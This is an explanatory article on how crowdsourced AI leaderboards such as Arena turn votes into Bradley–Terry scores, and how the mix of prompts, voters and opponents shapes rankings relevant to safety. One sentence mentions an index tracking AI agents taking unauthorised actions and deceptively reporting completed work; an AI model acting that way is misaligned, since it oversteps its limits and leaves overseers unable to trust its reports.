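# Reweighting crowdsourced AI model rankings toward safety-relevant prompts

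## What does a crowdsourced model ranking measure?

A crowdsourced model ranking orders AI language models by the votes of ordinary users. Visitors to a website type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the one they like better. A statistical procedure then turns millions of these choices into one score for each model. The best-known ranking of this kind is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. AI developers cite it widely.

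Users choose what to ask, including questions about broken code, cover letters, riddles and homework. Some ask questions where a bad answer could hurt somebody, and a hospital or regulator may care about little else. Pollsters have a similar problem when the people who answer a survey differ from the population they want to measure, and they correct for it by weighting the responses. Whether weighting can also turn arena votes into a ranking for safety-relevant questions depends on what the published number averages over.

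### From prompt to vote

Arena grew out of a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and began collecting votes in April 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues that set out the method, reported about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models by January 2024. On 22 November 2026, Arena counted 9,241,799 votes, almost forty times as many, and 427 models on its text leaderboard. Other leaderboards rank models for images, video or web development. In *$100M in eight months*, the company's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, put the total across the platform at more than 82 million votes in mid-2026.

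A battle is one comparison between two models. A user might ask for a polite email to a landlord about a broken boiler. Arena sends the request to two models and shows both answers without the models' names. The user can vote for either answer, call a tie, or click "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the user has chosen, and it draws new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote does not count towards the ranking if the user picked the two models by name.

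The user gives no reasons or scores. Chiang and colleagues chose this format because a large crowd of strangers cannot share a grading rubric, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. As a result, a vote records only a preference. The email to the landlord can cite a law that does not exist and still win because the user likes its tone.

### From votes to a score

Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one strength number. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, the chance that A wins a vote against B is

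P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(b − a))

When a and b are equal, the chance is one half, and it approaches 1 as a rises further above b. The chance depends only on the difference between the strengths, so adding ten to every strength would not change any prediction. Zermelo introduced the formula in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*). The formula also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players.

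The strengths can't be observed directly, so Arena estimates them by maximum likelihood. For any trial set of strengths, the formula gives a probability for each vote that users cast. Software adds up the logarithms of those probabilities, one for each vote, and adjusts the strengths until the sum is as large as possible. In the 2024 method, as Ameli and colleagues describe it, a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. In its first months the site instead used the Elo system from chess, which updates two ratings after every game and so depends on the order of the games. LMSYS, which then ran the site, announced the switch in a December 2023 blog post, also titled *Chatbot Arena* (2023), and reported much more stable ratings.

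A two-model example shows how a win rate becomes a score. Suppose A wins 640 of 1,000 battles against B. The likelihood is highest when the formula gives A a 0.64 chance of winning, so a − b = ln(0.64/0.36) = 0.575. Arena then converts this difference to the chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of strength becomes 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, so A leads by about 100 points. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a tutorial that reproduces code from the site, lists the constants as a base of 10, a scale of 400 and a starting rating of 1,000. Arena calls the rescaling "purely cosmetic". To keep scores comparable from month to month, the site has also fixed one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and placed all the others relative to it, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

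The same arithmetic converts a gap in points into an expected win rate. On the November 2026 leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520, a gap that amounts to a win rate of 51% for the leader. Muse Spark 1.2, in fifteenth place and 34 points behind the leader, should still win about 45 battles in 100 against it. The leader wins easily only against much weaker models, such as Granite 4.1 8B, which has 1,305 points and should lose 78 times in 100. Near the top, users barely prefer one model to the next, so small changes in scores can reorder the list.

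Each score also has a confidence interval, since a different set of visitors would have voted a little differently. Arena used to compute it by bootstrapping, which means resampling the votes many times and recalculating the scores each time. In July 2025 it moved to a closed formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computation, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. For early September 2026, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Claude Fable 5 at 1,507 ± 5 on 27,189 votes and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,505 ± 4 on 72,099. Their intervals, 1,502 to 1,512 and 1,501 to 1,509, overlap, so we can't tell from the votes which model is better. Arena therefore prints a "rank spread" beside each rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own.

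A rating based on few votes has a wide margin of error. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena lists a model once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes. A model that won half of exactly 1,000 battles would have a margin of about ±22 points, even if its opponents' strengths were known perfectly. Twenty-two points is roughly the gap between first and sixth place in November 2026.

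Arena also applies style control, which corrects for how answers are presented. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added differences in answer length and formatting to the regression, so that the model strengths compare answers of similar length and layout. With this correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, though the method does not separate padding from length that makes an answer better.

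### The prompt mix inside the score

Style control adjusts for how models answer but not for what users ask, which also affects the score. The prompt mix is the share of each kind of prompt in a set of battles. In data from spring and summer 2025, LMArena labelled 25.78% of prompts as coding, 11.65% as creative writing, 6.94% as mathematics and 37.33% as "hard prompts". A prompt can carry several labels, so the full list adds up to more than 100%. The mix also changes over time. English accounted for 77% of conversations in the January 2024 data and slightly more than half in mid-2025.

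A made-up example shows what the mix does to a score. Suppose 95 of every 100 prompts are everyday requests, on which users prefer model A to model B 60% of the time. The other 5 are medical questions, on which they prefer A only 40% of the time. A's overall win rate is

0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.59

which puts A 63 points ahead. If half the prompts were medical, the win rate would be 0.50 and the lead would vanish. With medical prompts only, B would lead by 70 points. The models are the same in all three cases, and so are the users' tastes.

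The target mix is the mix of prompts for which one wants a ranking. A hospital might want one made up largely of medical questions. Anyone who treats the overall score as a general verdict implicitly accepts the collected mix as the target. The arithmetic is less tidy with hundreds of models than in the example, but the same principle applies. Each vote adds one term to the likelihood, so a kind of prompt that makes up a quarter of the battles supplies about a quarter of the terms. In the formal definition that Chiang and colleagues give, the score depends on a joint distribution of model pairs and votes. The definition has no separate symbol for the prompt because this distribution already averages over prompts.

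Nobody chose those shares; they reflect whatever users typed into a text box that Chiang and colleagues left empty to attract varied questions. Arena's later decisions have changed the shares, mostly as a side effect. In July 2025 it capped the number of votes that any very common prompt could contribute, which removed around 10% of all votes. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site had turned into battles midway. This brought in the extra votes Arena wanted, but it also raised coding's weight in the overall score because, as Arena noted, the new battles lean towards longer queries, harder prompts and coding.

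Chiang and colleagues argued in 2024 that the collected mix resembles real use, and live questions from a broad public are surely closer to everyday use than a fixed exam is. But people who visit a site to compare chatbots are not a random sample of people who use them. Even a perfect record of everyday use would weight prompts by how often they occur. A question about an overdose that comes up once in a thousand conversations would get a thousandth of the weight, the same as an equally rare question about a film title.

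The confidence interval describes how far a score might move if Arena collected another batch of votes with the same mix. Ten times as many votes would narrow the interval around the same average, but the score still wouldn't reflect the target mix of a user whose mix differs from Arena's.

Arena publishes separate rankings for some kinds of prompt. According to its help pages, "Overall" is the default setting of a filter. Readers can switch to expert prompts or to a single occupation, and the order of the models changes. This helps readers whose interest matches one of the filters, but it doesn't let them combine the filters in proportions they choose.

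### Weighting model pairs and weighting prompts

Arena already reweights its votes, but only by pair of models, which doesn't address the mix of prompts. New and leading models get extra battles. If the Bradley–Terry formula described voters perfectly, this would affect only the precision of the scores. Because the formula is an approximation, a model's score would, without a correction, give extra weight to its results against the opponents it met most often.

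Chiang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each battle's term in the likelihood by the probability that the site would draw that pair. A pair that comes up nine times as often as another gets a ninth of the weight per battle, so every pair counts the same in total. Arena-Rank, the open-source code behind the leaderboards, has a feature for the same purpose, which LMArena describes as a way to be fair to models with fewer battles. When Arena introduced an improved version in July 2025, the confidence intervals widened, because a few heavily weighted votes provide less information than many equally weighted ones.

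None of this changes the mix of prompts. Suppose models X and Y have met 900 times and X and Z 100 times, and 3% of the prompts in each set of battles are medical. That makes 27 medical battles in the first set and 3 in the second. To make the two pairs count equally, each battle between X and Z gets a weight of 9. The medical battles now have a total weight of 27 + 3 × 9 = 54, out of 900 + 100 × 9 = 1,800, which is still 3%. Arena promises in its policy that scores "remain unbiased" however the site sets its sampling probabilities, but that promise covers only the sampling of models, not of prompts.

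Weighting model pairs may unintentionally shift the prompt mix a little. The prompts for models that the site retired long ago came from users in 2023 and 2024, who asked different things from users in 2026, so giving extra weight to a rare pair of old models also gives extra weight to old prompts.

Correcting for prompts would require another weight on each battle, based on what the user asked. This would be easy to compute, because the function in the site's old notebook, as reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, already accepts an optional weight for each battle. Choosing the weights is harder, and the first step is to specify which prompts matter for safety.

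### High-stakes prompts and harmful requests

A prompt is high-stakes if a bad answer could seriously harm the user or someone else. For example, a parent might ask how much liquid paracetamol to give a 12-kilogram child. The parent needs the right dose, and a model that declines to give one may leave them guessing.

A harmful request is a prompt that could cause harm if a model fulfils it. For example, someone might ask for a text message that will trick bank customers into handing over their passwords. Declining may be the right answer, and a better-written message would be more harmful.

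The paracetamol question and the password message are both safety-relevant prompts, but a ranking cannot treat them alike. It should favour the model that gives more accurate help with the paracetamol question, but it may have to favour the model that helps less with the password message. If an evaluator gave the same large weight to every prompt that sounds dangerous, a model's score could rise either because it helped more accurately or because it helped less.

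Arena's published categories are at best a rough guide to safety-relevant prompts. The eight occupational rankings it introduced in November 2025 include "Medicine & Healthcare" and "Legal & Government", which probably contain high-stakes prompts along with a good deal of harmless homework. None of the eight is for harmful requests. In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive reports of completed work. It uses sessions where models carry out tasks as agents, so it does not rank their answers to dangerous questions.

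The closest figure for harmful requests is old. Chiang and colleagues ran the site's conversations through OpenAI's moderation filter, an automatic check for unsafe content, and it flagged 3% of user requests. That figure doesn't show how common high-stakes prompts are, because such a filter wouldn't be expected to flag the parent's question about paracetamol.

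## How much do rankings move when the mix of prompts changes?

A small change in the prompt mix can reverse the order of two closely matched models. Suppose users prefer model A to model B on 52% of everyday prompts but on only 35% of high-stakes prompts, and everyday prompts make up 95% of the battles. A's overall win rate is

0.95 × 0.52 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.5115

or 51.15%, which puts A about 8 points ahead. Now let h be the share of high-stakes prompts. A's win rate becomes 0.52 − 0.17h, and it falls to one half when h = 0.02/0.17, or 11.8%. Above that share, B leads.

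The flip share is A's win rate on everyday prompts minus one half, divided by the difference between A's two win rates. If A won 60% of everyday prompts instead of 52%, the share would be 0.10/0.25, or 40%. The mix therefore matters most between models of similar strength, such as those at the top of Arena's list, and much less between models of very different strength. In November 2026, for example, Granite 4.1 8B trailed the leader by 222 points overall and by 197 on software prompts alone.

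How often real rankings flip depends on how unevenly models perform across kinds of prompt. Arena and its rivals have published some figures on this, mostly for difficult prompts and coding.

### General and expert prompts

In November 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, launched a separate ranking for expert prompts. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, the language model DeepSeek-V3 classifies each prompt, without seeing the answers, by whether it shows the reasoning and framing of an expert. About 5.5% of prompts pass. Nobody checks who the users are, although the company has described these as the hardest prompts "from expert users". Examples include a request for a probability on an infinite binary tree, accurate to ten decimal places, and a question about which communication failures led a controller to route a train onto an occupied line.

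LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares general and expert scores for 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025. On general prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460 and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1,465. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1,545 and Grok 1,440. These scores imply that Opus's win rate against Grok rises from 49% on general prompts to 65% on expert ones. Replacing about 5% of the general prompts with expert ones would make their scores equal.

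Thinking models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while other models lost a median of 9. Versions of GPT-4o lost between 29 and 39 points. One exception to the pattern was Opus 4.5, which gained 85 points with thinking switched off and about 52 with it on.

Because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero, these individual gains and losses depend on how LMArena aligned the two scales, but the 110-point swing between Opus and Grok does not. Some of that swing may arise because expert prompts separate models more sharply in general. When LMArena drew random samples with equal numbers of votes, the top 30 models spanned 56 points on all prompts and 84 on expert prompts. But stretching the scale would only widen an existing gap, not turn a 5-point deficit into a lead.

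Noise is a more serious worry, because expert scores are based on far fewer votes. In the first expert ranking, the margins of error for the top 30 models ranged from ±12 to ±36 points. Even if both scores were off by 36 points in opposite directions, Opus would still lead Grok on expert prompts. But the 5-point gap on general prompts could easily have been chance.

Opus is also ahead on general prompts in newer figures. On Arena's overall list of 22 November 2026, Opus 4.5 ranked 54th and Grok 4.1 ranked 69th. When Arena counted only software and IT prompts, Opus rose to 45th and Grok fell to 87th. Ranks exaggerate such movements a little, because a few points can make a difference of many places in the middle of a list of 427 models.

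The top models rank somewhat differently on the software list than they do overall. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads both lists, but its lead over Gemini 4 Argon shrinks from 7 points overall to 1 on software. Claude Fable 5.2 and 5.1, eighth and ninth overall, drop out of the top fifteen. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a cheap model outside the overall top fifteen, ranks thirteenth on software, where it trails the leader by 20 points instead of 46.

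These comparisons understate the contrast between software and other prompts, because a third of the votes in the overall ranking come from software prompts. If Carbon leads Argon by 7 points overall and by 1 on software, it should lead by roughly 10 on the other prompts.

Difficult prompts can also consistently favour one model while barely changing the overall ranking. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives an example. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs Showdown inside its own chat application. Users occasionally see two anonymous answers during a conversation, one from the model they were already using and one from a challenger, and may vote.

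Scale AI compared Claude models with their thinking versions, which isolates the effect of thinking because the underlying model is the same. The thinking versions won on difficult prompts, but thinking made little difference on easier ones. Difficult prompts were too rare to raise the thinking versions in the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1,075 without thinking and 1,033 with it.

The rarity of hard prompts doesn't explain all of that gap. Showdown's scores correct for loading time as well as for length and formatting. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of care, so the correction lowers the scores of slow models, such as thinking models. Before any correction, Claude Opus 4.1 tied with its thinking version for second place, but Sonnet 4 was already ahead of its thinking version, in fifth place versus seventh.

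### What people ask on three platforms

Showdown's hard prompts might have had more effect on Arena, where users ask for different things. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a third platform, also called compar:IA, which the French government runs. It opened in October 2024 and had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. The three platforms use different prompt categories and sort prompts automatically, with some mistakes, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

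| | Arena | Showdown | compar:IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Visitors to a public website | Registered users of Scale AI's chat application | Visitors to a French public service |
| Technical prompts | Coding 25.78%, mathematics 6.94% | Coding 12.4%, reasoning 4.0% | Science and technology 17.67% |
| Main language | English, slightly over half | English, 64.8% | French, 89.14% |
| Date of figures | Summer 2025 | September 2025 | February 2026 |

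Coding's share of prompts is twice as large on Arena as on Showdown, and that difference can reverse the order of two models without an error in either ranking. A model that wins 60% of its coding battles against a rival and 47% of the others would win 50.4% overall with Arena's share of coding, and rank above the rival. With Showdown's share, it would win 48.6% and rank below.

On compar:IA, health accounts for 3.20% of the topic labels and law for 3.48%. As on Arena, labels can overlap, so these aren't exactly shares of prompts. But if the two topics together made up less than 7% of the battles, they would be well below the 11.8% needed to reverse the order in the opening example.

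The operators make different claims about how representative their prompt mixes are. LMArena presents its occupational shares as the natural frequencies of the fields on its platform, which is accurate but doesn't establish how the platform compares with use elsewhere. Scale AI concludes that Showdown "closely reflects real-world usage", with no sign of a strong skew towards enthusiasts, because around 60% of participants took part in three battles or fewer. This shows that a few heavy users don't dominate the votes, but not that the participants resemble the public, and nearly nine in ten of them had attended university or were still there.

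Termignon and colleagues are the most cautious, calling their ranking "indicative rather than definitive" partly because of the prompt mix. Because compar:IA may publish any prompt, they expect people to withhold confidential or work-related questions, which leaves law and healthcare thinly covered. The privacy filter also removes about 5% of conversations from the published data. I expect it removes medical and legal conversations at the highest rate, though the paper gives no breakdown by topic.

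Schools and universities also use compar:IA heavily, which may explain why education is its second-largest topic. Termignon and colleagues suspect that people on any site of this kind write short prompts to test the models instead of bringing tasks they need done.

Arena's prompts have gaps too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) notes that Arena capped prompts at 12,000 characters, which would rule out many contracts and case files. It also cites a released set of 33,000 Arena conversations that includes dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none that mention Chaucer.

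The mix on a single platform can also change quickly. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts rose from 1% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese prompts reached 16.4% in March 2024 and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. Retired models keep scores based on the prompts people sent when those models were active.

Singh and colleagues simulated how a changing mix of tasks could affect a ranking, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B, for example, beat model D 90% of the time on the first task and 20% of the time on the second. The first 1,000 battles came mostly from the first task, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the second. When D retired at the halfway point, the Bradley–Terry scores put the models in a completely different order than when all four played throughout, with B and C too high and A and D too low. Singh and colleagues invented the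 win rates, so the simulation shows that the problem can arise but not how large it is on Arena.

### Tuning a model to a known mix

So far the models have stayed fixed while the mix changed, but developers who know the mix can also change a model to suit it. If a quarter of the prompts involve code and very few involve medicine, extra work on code will raise the score more than the same work on medicine. Developers can train on old arena conversations, write artificial prompts that resemble them, or adjust how much of each subject goes into the training data.

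Suppose the developer of model A in the opening example does this and raises A's win rate on everyday prompts from 52% to 55%, with no change on high-stakes prompts. A's overall lead grows, and the share of high-stakes prompts needed to put B ahead rises from 11.8% to 25%, although A is no better at answering them.

Past prompts are a useful guide to future ones. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Cohere, examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere. They found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

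They then trained three versions of the same small base model for the same number of steps. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data for the three versions, and Cohere's own training data made up the rest. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. GPT-4o judged each version's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

The version without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, while the two trained with it won 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so adding Arena data did not raise scores there. Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were specific to Arena's kind of prompt. Their abstract reports the largest relative gain as "up to 112%".

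LMArena objected to that figure in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The company pointed out that ArenaHard is a static benchmark with an AI judge and no human votes, and said the experiment therefore doesn't support a claim about Arena.

LMArena is right that the experiment measured win rates with an AI judge. Nobody entered the three versions in live battles, and a win rate that doubled with an AI judge might not double with human voters. Singh and colleagues used ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation describes models in general, and it could be weaker for a model trained on the kind of prompt in the test.

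Another difficulty, which LMArena didn't raise, is that arena conversations contain answers as well as prompts, so the trained versions may have picked up a style of answer that the judge liked. The experiment can't separate the effect of style from the effect of practice on the right topics, and a multiple-choice test wouldn't reveal a better style. I think the result is good evidence that arena data helps a model on arena-like tests, but weak evidence about how much of that help comes from knowing the mix of prompts.

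The best-known case of tuning for the live ranking is from April 2025, when Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that Arena said was "customized" to "optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in an interview that the version Meta released had no such tuning and ranked lower (also quoted in Willison, 2025). This case has the same ambiguity, because Meta may have tuned for tone, for topics or for both.

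Scale AI tries to limit tuning by withholding the votes behind Showdown's rankings. It also waits 60 days before giving outsiders any very similar data. This delay helps less if people keep asking the same questions.

### When the voters change too

Arena's general and expert rankings differ in their prompts and probably also in their voters. Someone who submits a hard problem in probability theory is likely to know more mathematics than the average visitor, and may judge answers differently. If Opus 4.5 does better on expert prompts, either its answers to them are better or the people who write them like its answers more.

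Scale AI has some evidence on this because it knows its users' occupations. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took job titles from users' CVs and had a language model sort them into twelve professions. They studied 583,043 ordinary prompts to see what people in each profession ask, and 108,176 prompts from Showdown battles to see which models they prefer.

To test whether profession affects votes, they compared how well two regressions predicted the votes, one with profession and one without. Including profession added 209 parameters. Extra parameters improve the fit a little by chance, so the test statistic would be about 209 if profession made no difference. It was 393, or 305 when both regressions also included the prompt's topic. Both are far more than chance would produce.

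Topic therefore explains only part of the difference between professions. The test shows that an effect exists, but the effect could be small, since a sample this large can detect small differences. Gu and colleagues also compared rankings within a single topic, using 32,535 battles about coding. Software engineers gave all four models in the Claude 4.5 family clearly higher scores than other users did.

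Even this doesn't hold the prompts constant, because engineers ask different coding questions from other users. Technology professionals wrote half of the prompts about managing large-scale infrastructure, compared with 30% of technology prompts overall and 19% of those about building and managing AI models. Methods that rank models on individual prompts, such as Prompt-to-Leaderboard, are meant to capture this variation within a category as broad as coding.

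The same problem would affect a ranking for medical questions. On Scale AI's platform, health professionals wrote only 11% of the health prompts. The share was 24% for prompts about treating severe psychiatric disorders and under 3% for prompts about sleep and fatigue. Giving health prompts more weight would mostly give more weight to lay people's preferences on the questions lay people ask. None of these comparisons had doctors and patients judge the same pairs of answers, which would be needed to separate the effect of the prompts from that of the voters.

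None of them isolates safety-relevant prompts either. Expert prompts are a poor substitute for high-stakes ones, although both call for accuracy. A wrong answer to the problem about the binary tree could hardly hurt anyone, while a parent's question about a paracetamol dose is high-stakes but may be too plainly worded to count as expert. The two kinds of prompt can also favour different models. In LMArena's November 2025 analysis, GPT-4o lost heavily on expert prompts but was among the high scorers in medicine and healthcare.

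Arena's "both bad" votes, in which users reject both answers, offer another clue about high-stakes fields. AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026) summarises a talk in which Peter Gostev of Arena presented them. In battles between the 25 strongest models, the share of these votes fell from 17–20% before thinking models appeared to about 9% in the latest data. On expert software prompts, it fell from 23.5% in spring 2024 to 13% in early 2026. It fell less on expert prompts in medicine, finance and law. Gostev warned that users now ask harder questions and expect more, so the models' answers in a field may have improved even if the share fell slowly.

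There isn't even a clue of that kind for harmful requests. Showdown's classifier has a label for "adversarial" prompts, such as a request for ways to hack into a boss's computer, but Scale AI's report doesn't rank models separately on them.

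## What does one score mean when models are good at different things?

A ranking gives each model one score, even when two models are each better on different prompts. The score depends on how the evaluator averages over prompts, and two reasonable ways of averaging can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

Suppose model A wins 56% of its battles against model B on everyday prompts, which make up nine-tenths of the mix, and 2% on medical prompts, which make up the rest. Its average win rate is

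0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.506

so A leads. An evaluator could also score the two categories separately and average the scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, A's lead over B is the logarithm of its odds of winning, or its log-odds. That is ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.241 on everyday prompts and ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.892 on medical ones. The average is

0.9 × 0.241 + 0.1 × (−3.892) = −0.172

so A trails. The table converts these figures to Arena's scale.

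| | A's win rate | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday prompts | 56% | +42 |
| Medical prompts | 2% | −676 |
| Average win rate, converted to points | 50.6% | +4 |
| Average of the two category scores | – | −30 |

The votes and the prompt mix are the same in both calculations.

### Average win rate or average score

Arena's score follows the win rate. The site fits one set of strengths to all the votes at once (a pooled fit), and with only two models the strengths can match A's overall win rate exactly. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same principle to rank models for any group of prompts. Its system predicts a separate set of strengths for each prompt, averages the predicted win rates across the group, and then fits new strengths to the averages. With perfect predictions, this would give the same scores as a Bradley–Terry fit to unlimited votes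 on those prompts.

The two averages differ because log-odds can fall without limit as a win rate approaches zero. If A's win rate on medical prompts dropped from 2% to 0.2%, its pooled lead would shrink only from 4 points to 3, but the average of its category scores would drop from −30 to −70.

A pooled score can therefore hide a bad failure on a few prompts. Even if A lost every medical battle, its average win rate would be only 5.6 percentage points lower than if it did as well on medical prompts as on everyday ones. The developer can raise the average as much by gaining one percentage point on everyday prompts as by gaining nine on medical ones.

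Averaging the category scores would penalise A more heavily, but Frick and colleagues give two reasons against it. A model with a higher average score is not necessarily more likely to win an average battle, and the average has no simple relationship to the win rate. These are good reasons if the aim is to predict votes, but they matter less to a hospital that wants to avoid a model with one dangerous weakness.

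The hospital would have other problems with average scores, though. If A won none of its battles in a small category, its log-odds there would be minus infinity. And a 2% win rate doesn't establish that A's answers were much worse, because nearly all voters might have noticed the same small flaw.

### The choice of opponents

With three or more models, the pooled score also depends on how often each pair of models is compared. If every pair counts equally, the fitted strengths reproduce each model's average win rate against the others, so the models rank in order of that average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count.

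The ranking can change if some pairs of models battle more often than others. For example, suppose three models rank A, B, C on coding prompts, B, C, A on medical prompts, and C, A, B on legal prompts, and the three kinds of prompt are equally common. On each kind, a model wins 75% of its battles against the model one place below it and 90% against the model two places below. Averaged over the three kinds, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 53% of the time.

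If all three pairs of models battle equally often, the models get equal scores. But if 80% of the battles are between A and B, and the other two pairs have 10% each, A scores 19 points higher than B, with C halfway between them, even though the models, voters and prompts are the same.

Arena's weighting of model pairs prevents this, but its scores still depend on which models are on the list. If B's developer entered several near-copies of B, A's score would rise because A usually beats B, and C's score would fall.

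*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found cycles like this in language models' own choices. In one set of moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. For human answers to the same kind of dilemma, the paper estimated a mixture of two to three orderings. Neither result shows how common cycles are in Arena votes.

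### When a single score fits

A Bradley–Terry model can fit a mixture of preferences exactly if the odds multiply. For example, if A has odds of 2 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 3 to 1 against C, then A must have odds of 6 to 1 against C. In the cycle above, A's odds against B and B's odds against C are both about 1.14, so an exact fit would require A's odds against C to be about 1.31, but they are 0.875.

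Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, restate this condition in terms of how the data arise. If the winning and losing answers to a prompt come from two separate, independent processes, the preferences always fit a Bradley–Terry model. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Conversely, any preferences that fit the model could have come from two independent processes. The condition is likely to fail if, for example, someone produces each winning answer by editing the losing one.

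Scores can fit the results well even when the models' relative strengths vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose three models rank A, B, C on half the prompts and C, B, A on the other half, by the same margins. Each model then wins half its battles against each of the others. Three equal scores fit these win rates perfectly, although A and C are far apart on every prompt.

When the condition fails, the pooled fit is a compromise. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it minimises the gap between the true and fitted win probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard statistical distance) and weighted by how often each pair of models is compared. Chiang and colleagues use the same idea to define the Arena score as the best-fitting strengths, whether or not the formula is right. Their confidence intervals remain valid for those strengths even when the formula is wrong.

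More votes make the compromise more precise but don't remove the error. Pukdee and colleagues generated artificial comparisons among 16 items. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the preferences fit the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when they didn't. The scores converged on the same values in both cases.

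### Why votes do not reveal average utility

An evaluator might want to know how much good a model does on average, instead of how often it wins. Economists call the value of an outcome to a person its utility. Gölz and colleagues give every user a utility between 0 and 1 for each option and assume that each user votes according to a personal Bradley–Terry model:

P(user prefers x to y) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

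Here u(x) is the user's utility for x, and β sets how reliably users vote for the option they value more. At β = 5, a user picks an option with utility 1 over one with utility 0 about 99.3% of the time.

If each user votes once, no method can reliably find the option with the highest average utility, however many users vote. The proof uses the case of a small minority who care a great deal about one option and a large majority who care a little about all the others.

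For example, suppose β = 5 and 19.9% of users get a utility of 1 from model A and 0 from every other model. The other 80.1% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of its rivals. A wins 99.3% of the minority's votes against any rival and 37.8% of the majority's, or 50% overall. The rivals also tie with one another. Yet A's average utility is 0.199, about two and a half times each rival's 0.080. If one of the rivals, B, were the minority's favourite instead, the votes would look the same.

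The shape of the logistic curve causes the problem. If the chance of a vote rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, vote shares would reveal the average. But the curve flattens towards 0 and 1, so a user who cares ten times as much doesn't have ten times the effect on the vote.

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss as a ratio, which they call distortion: the best available average utility divided by the average utility of the option that a method selects. With one vote per user and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

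(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β))/(1 − exp(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. A rule called Maximal Lotteries, which picks among the options at random with carefully chosen probabilities, achieves this bound. For the Borda count, and so for a pooled Bradley–Terry fit, they can only guarantee a distortion below the square of that number, about 6.4.

They apply these results to Chatbot Arena by treating each combination of a user and a prompt as a separate "user". The 19.9% in the example could then represent a kind of prompt on which one model is far more useful than the others. They also show that the distortion can grow without limit if some pairs of models are compared much more often than others, and they worry about Arena giving new and leading models extra battles. Arena's pair weights largely correct for this, but they don't supply the information missing from each vote.

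These are worst-case results for populations that Gölz and colleagues designed to be difficult. They prove that a leaderboard can rank a much less useful model first, but don't estimate how often this happens.

### Repeated votes on the same prompt

Several votes from the same user on the same prompt would supply some of the missing information. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many of these repeated votes are needed to rank models by average utility across all users and tasks. They call a user with a particular task a context, and for each sampled context they collect d independent votes on one pair of models. They make no assumption about how preferences in one context relate to those in another. They take average utility as the goal without arguing for it, whereas work on "pluralistic leaderboards"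 aims for a ranking that holds up when users disagree.

Within one context, A's log-odds of beating B equal β times the difference in their utilities, so the difference in average utility is the average of the log-odds divided by β. Suppose that in the opening example A has a 2% chance of winning each medical battle and a 56% chance of winning each everyday battle. B then has the higher average utility, even though A wins more battles. If users differ within a category, even averaging the category scores would not give the average utility, because each category score is itself fitted to battles pooled across users.

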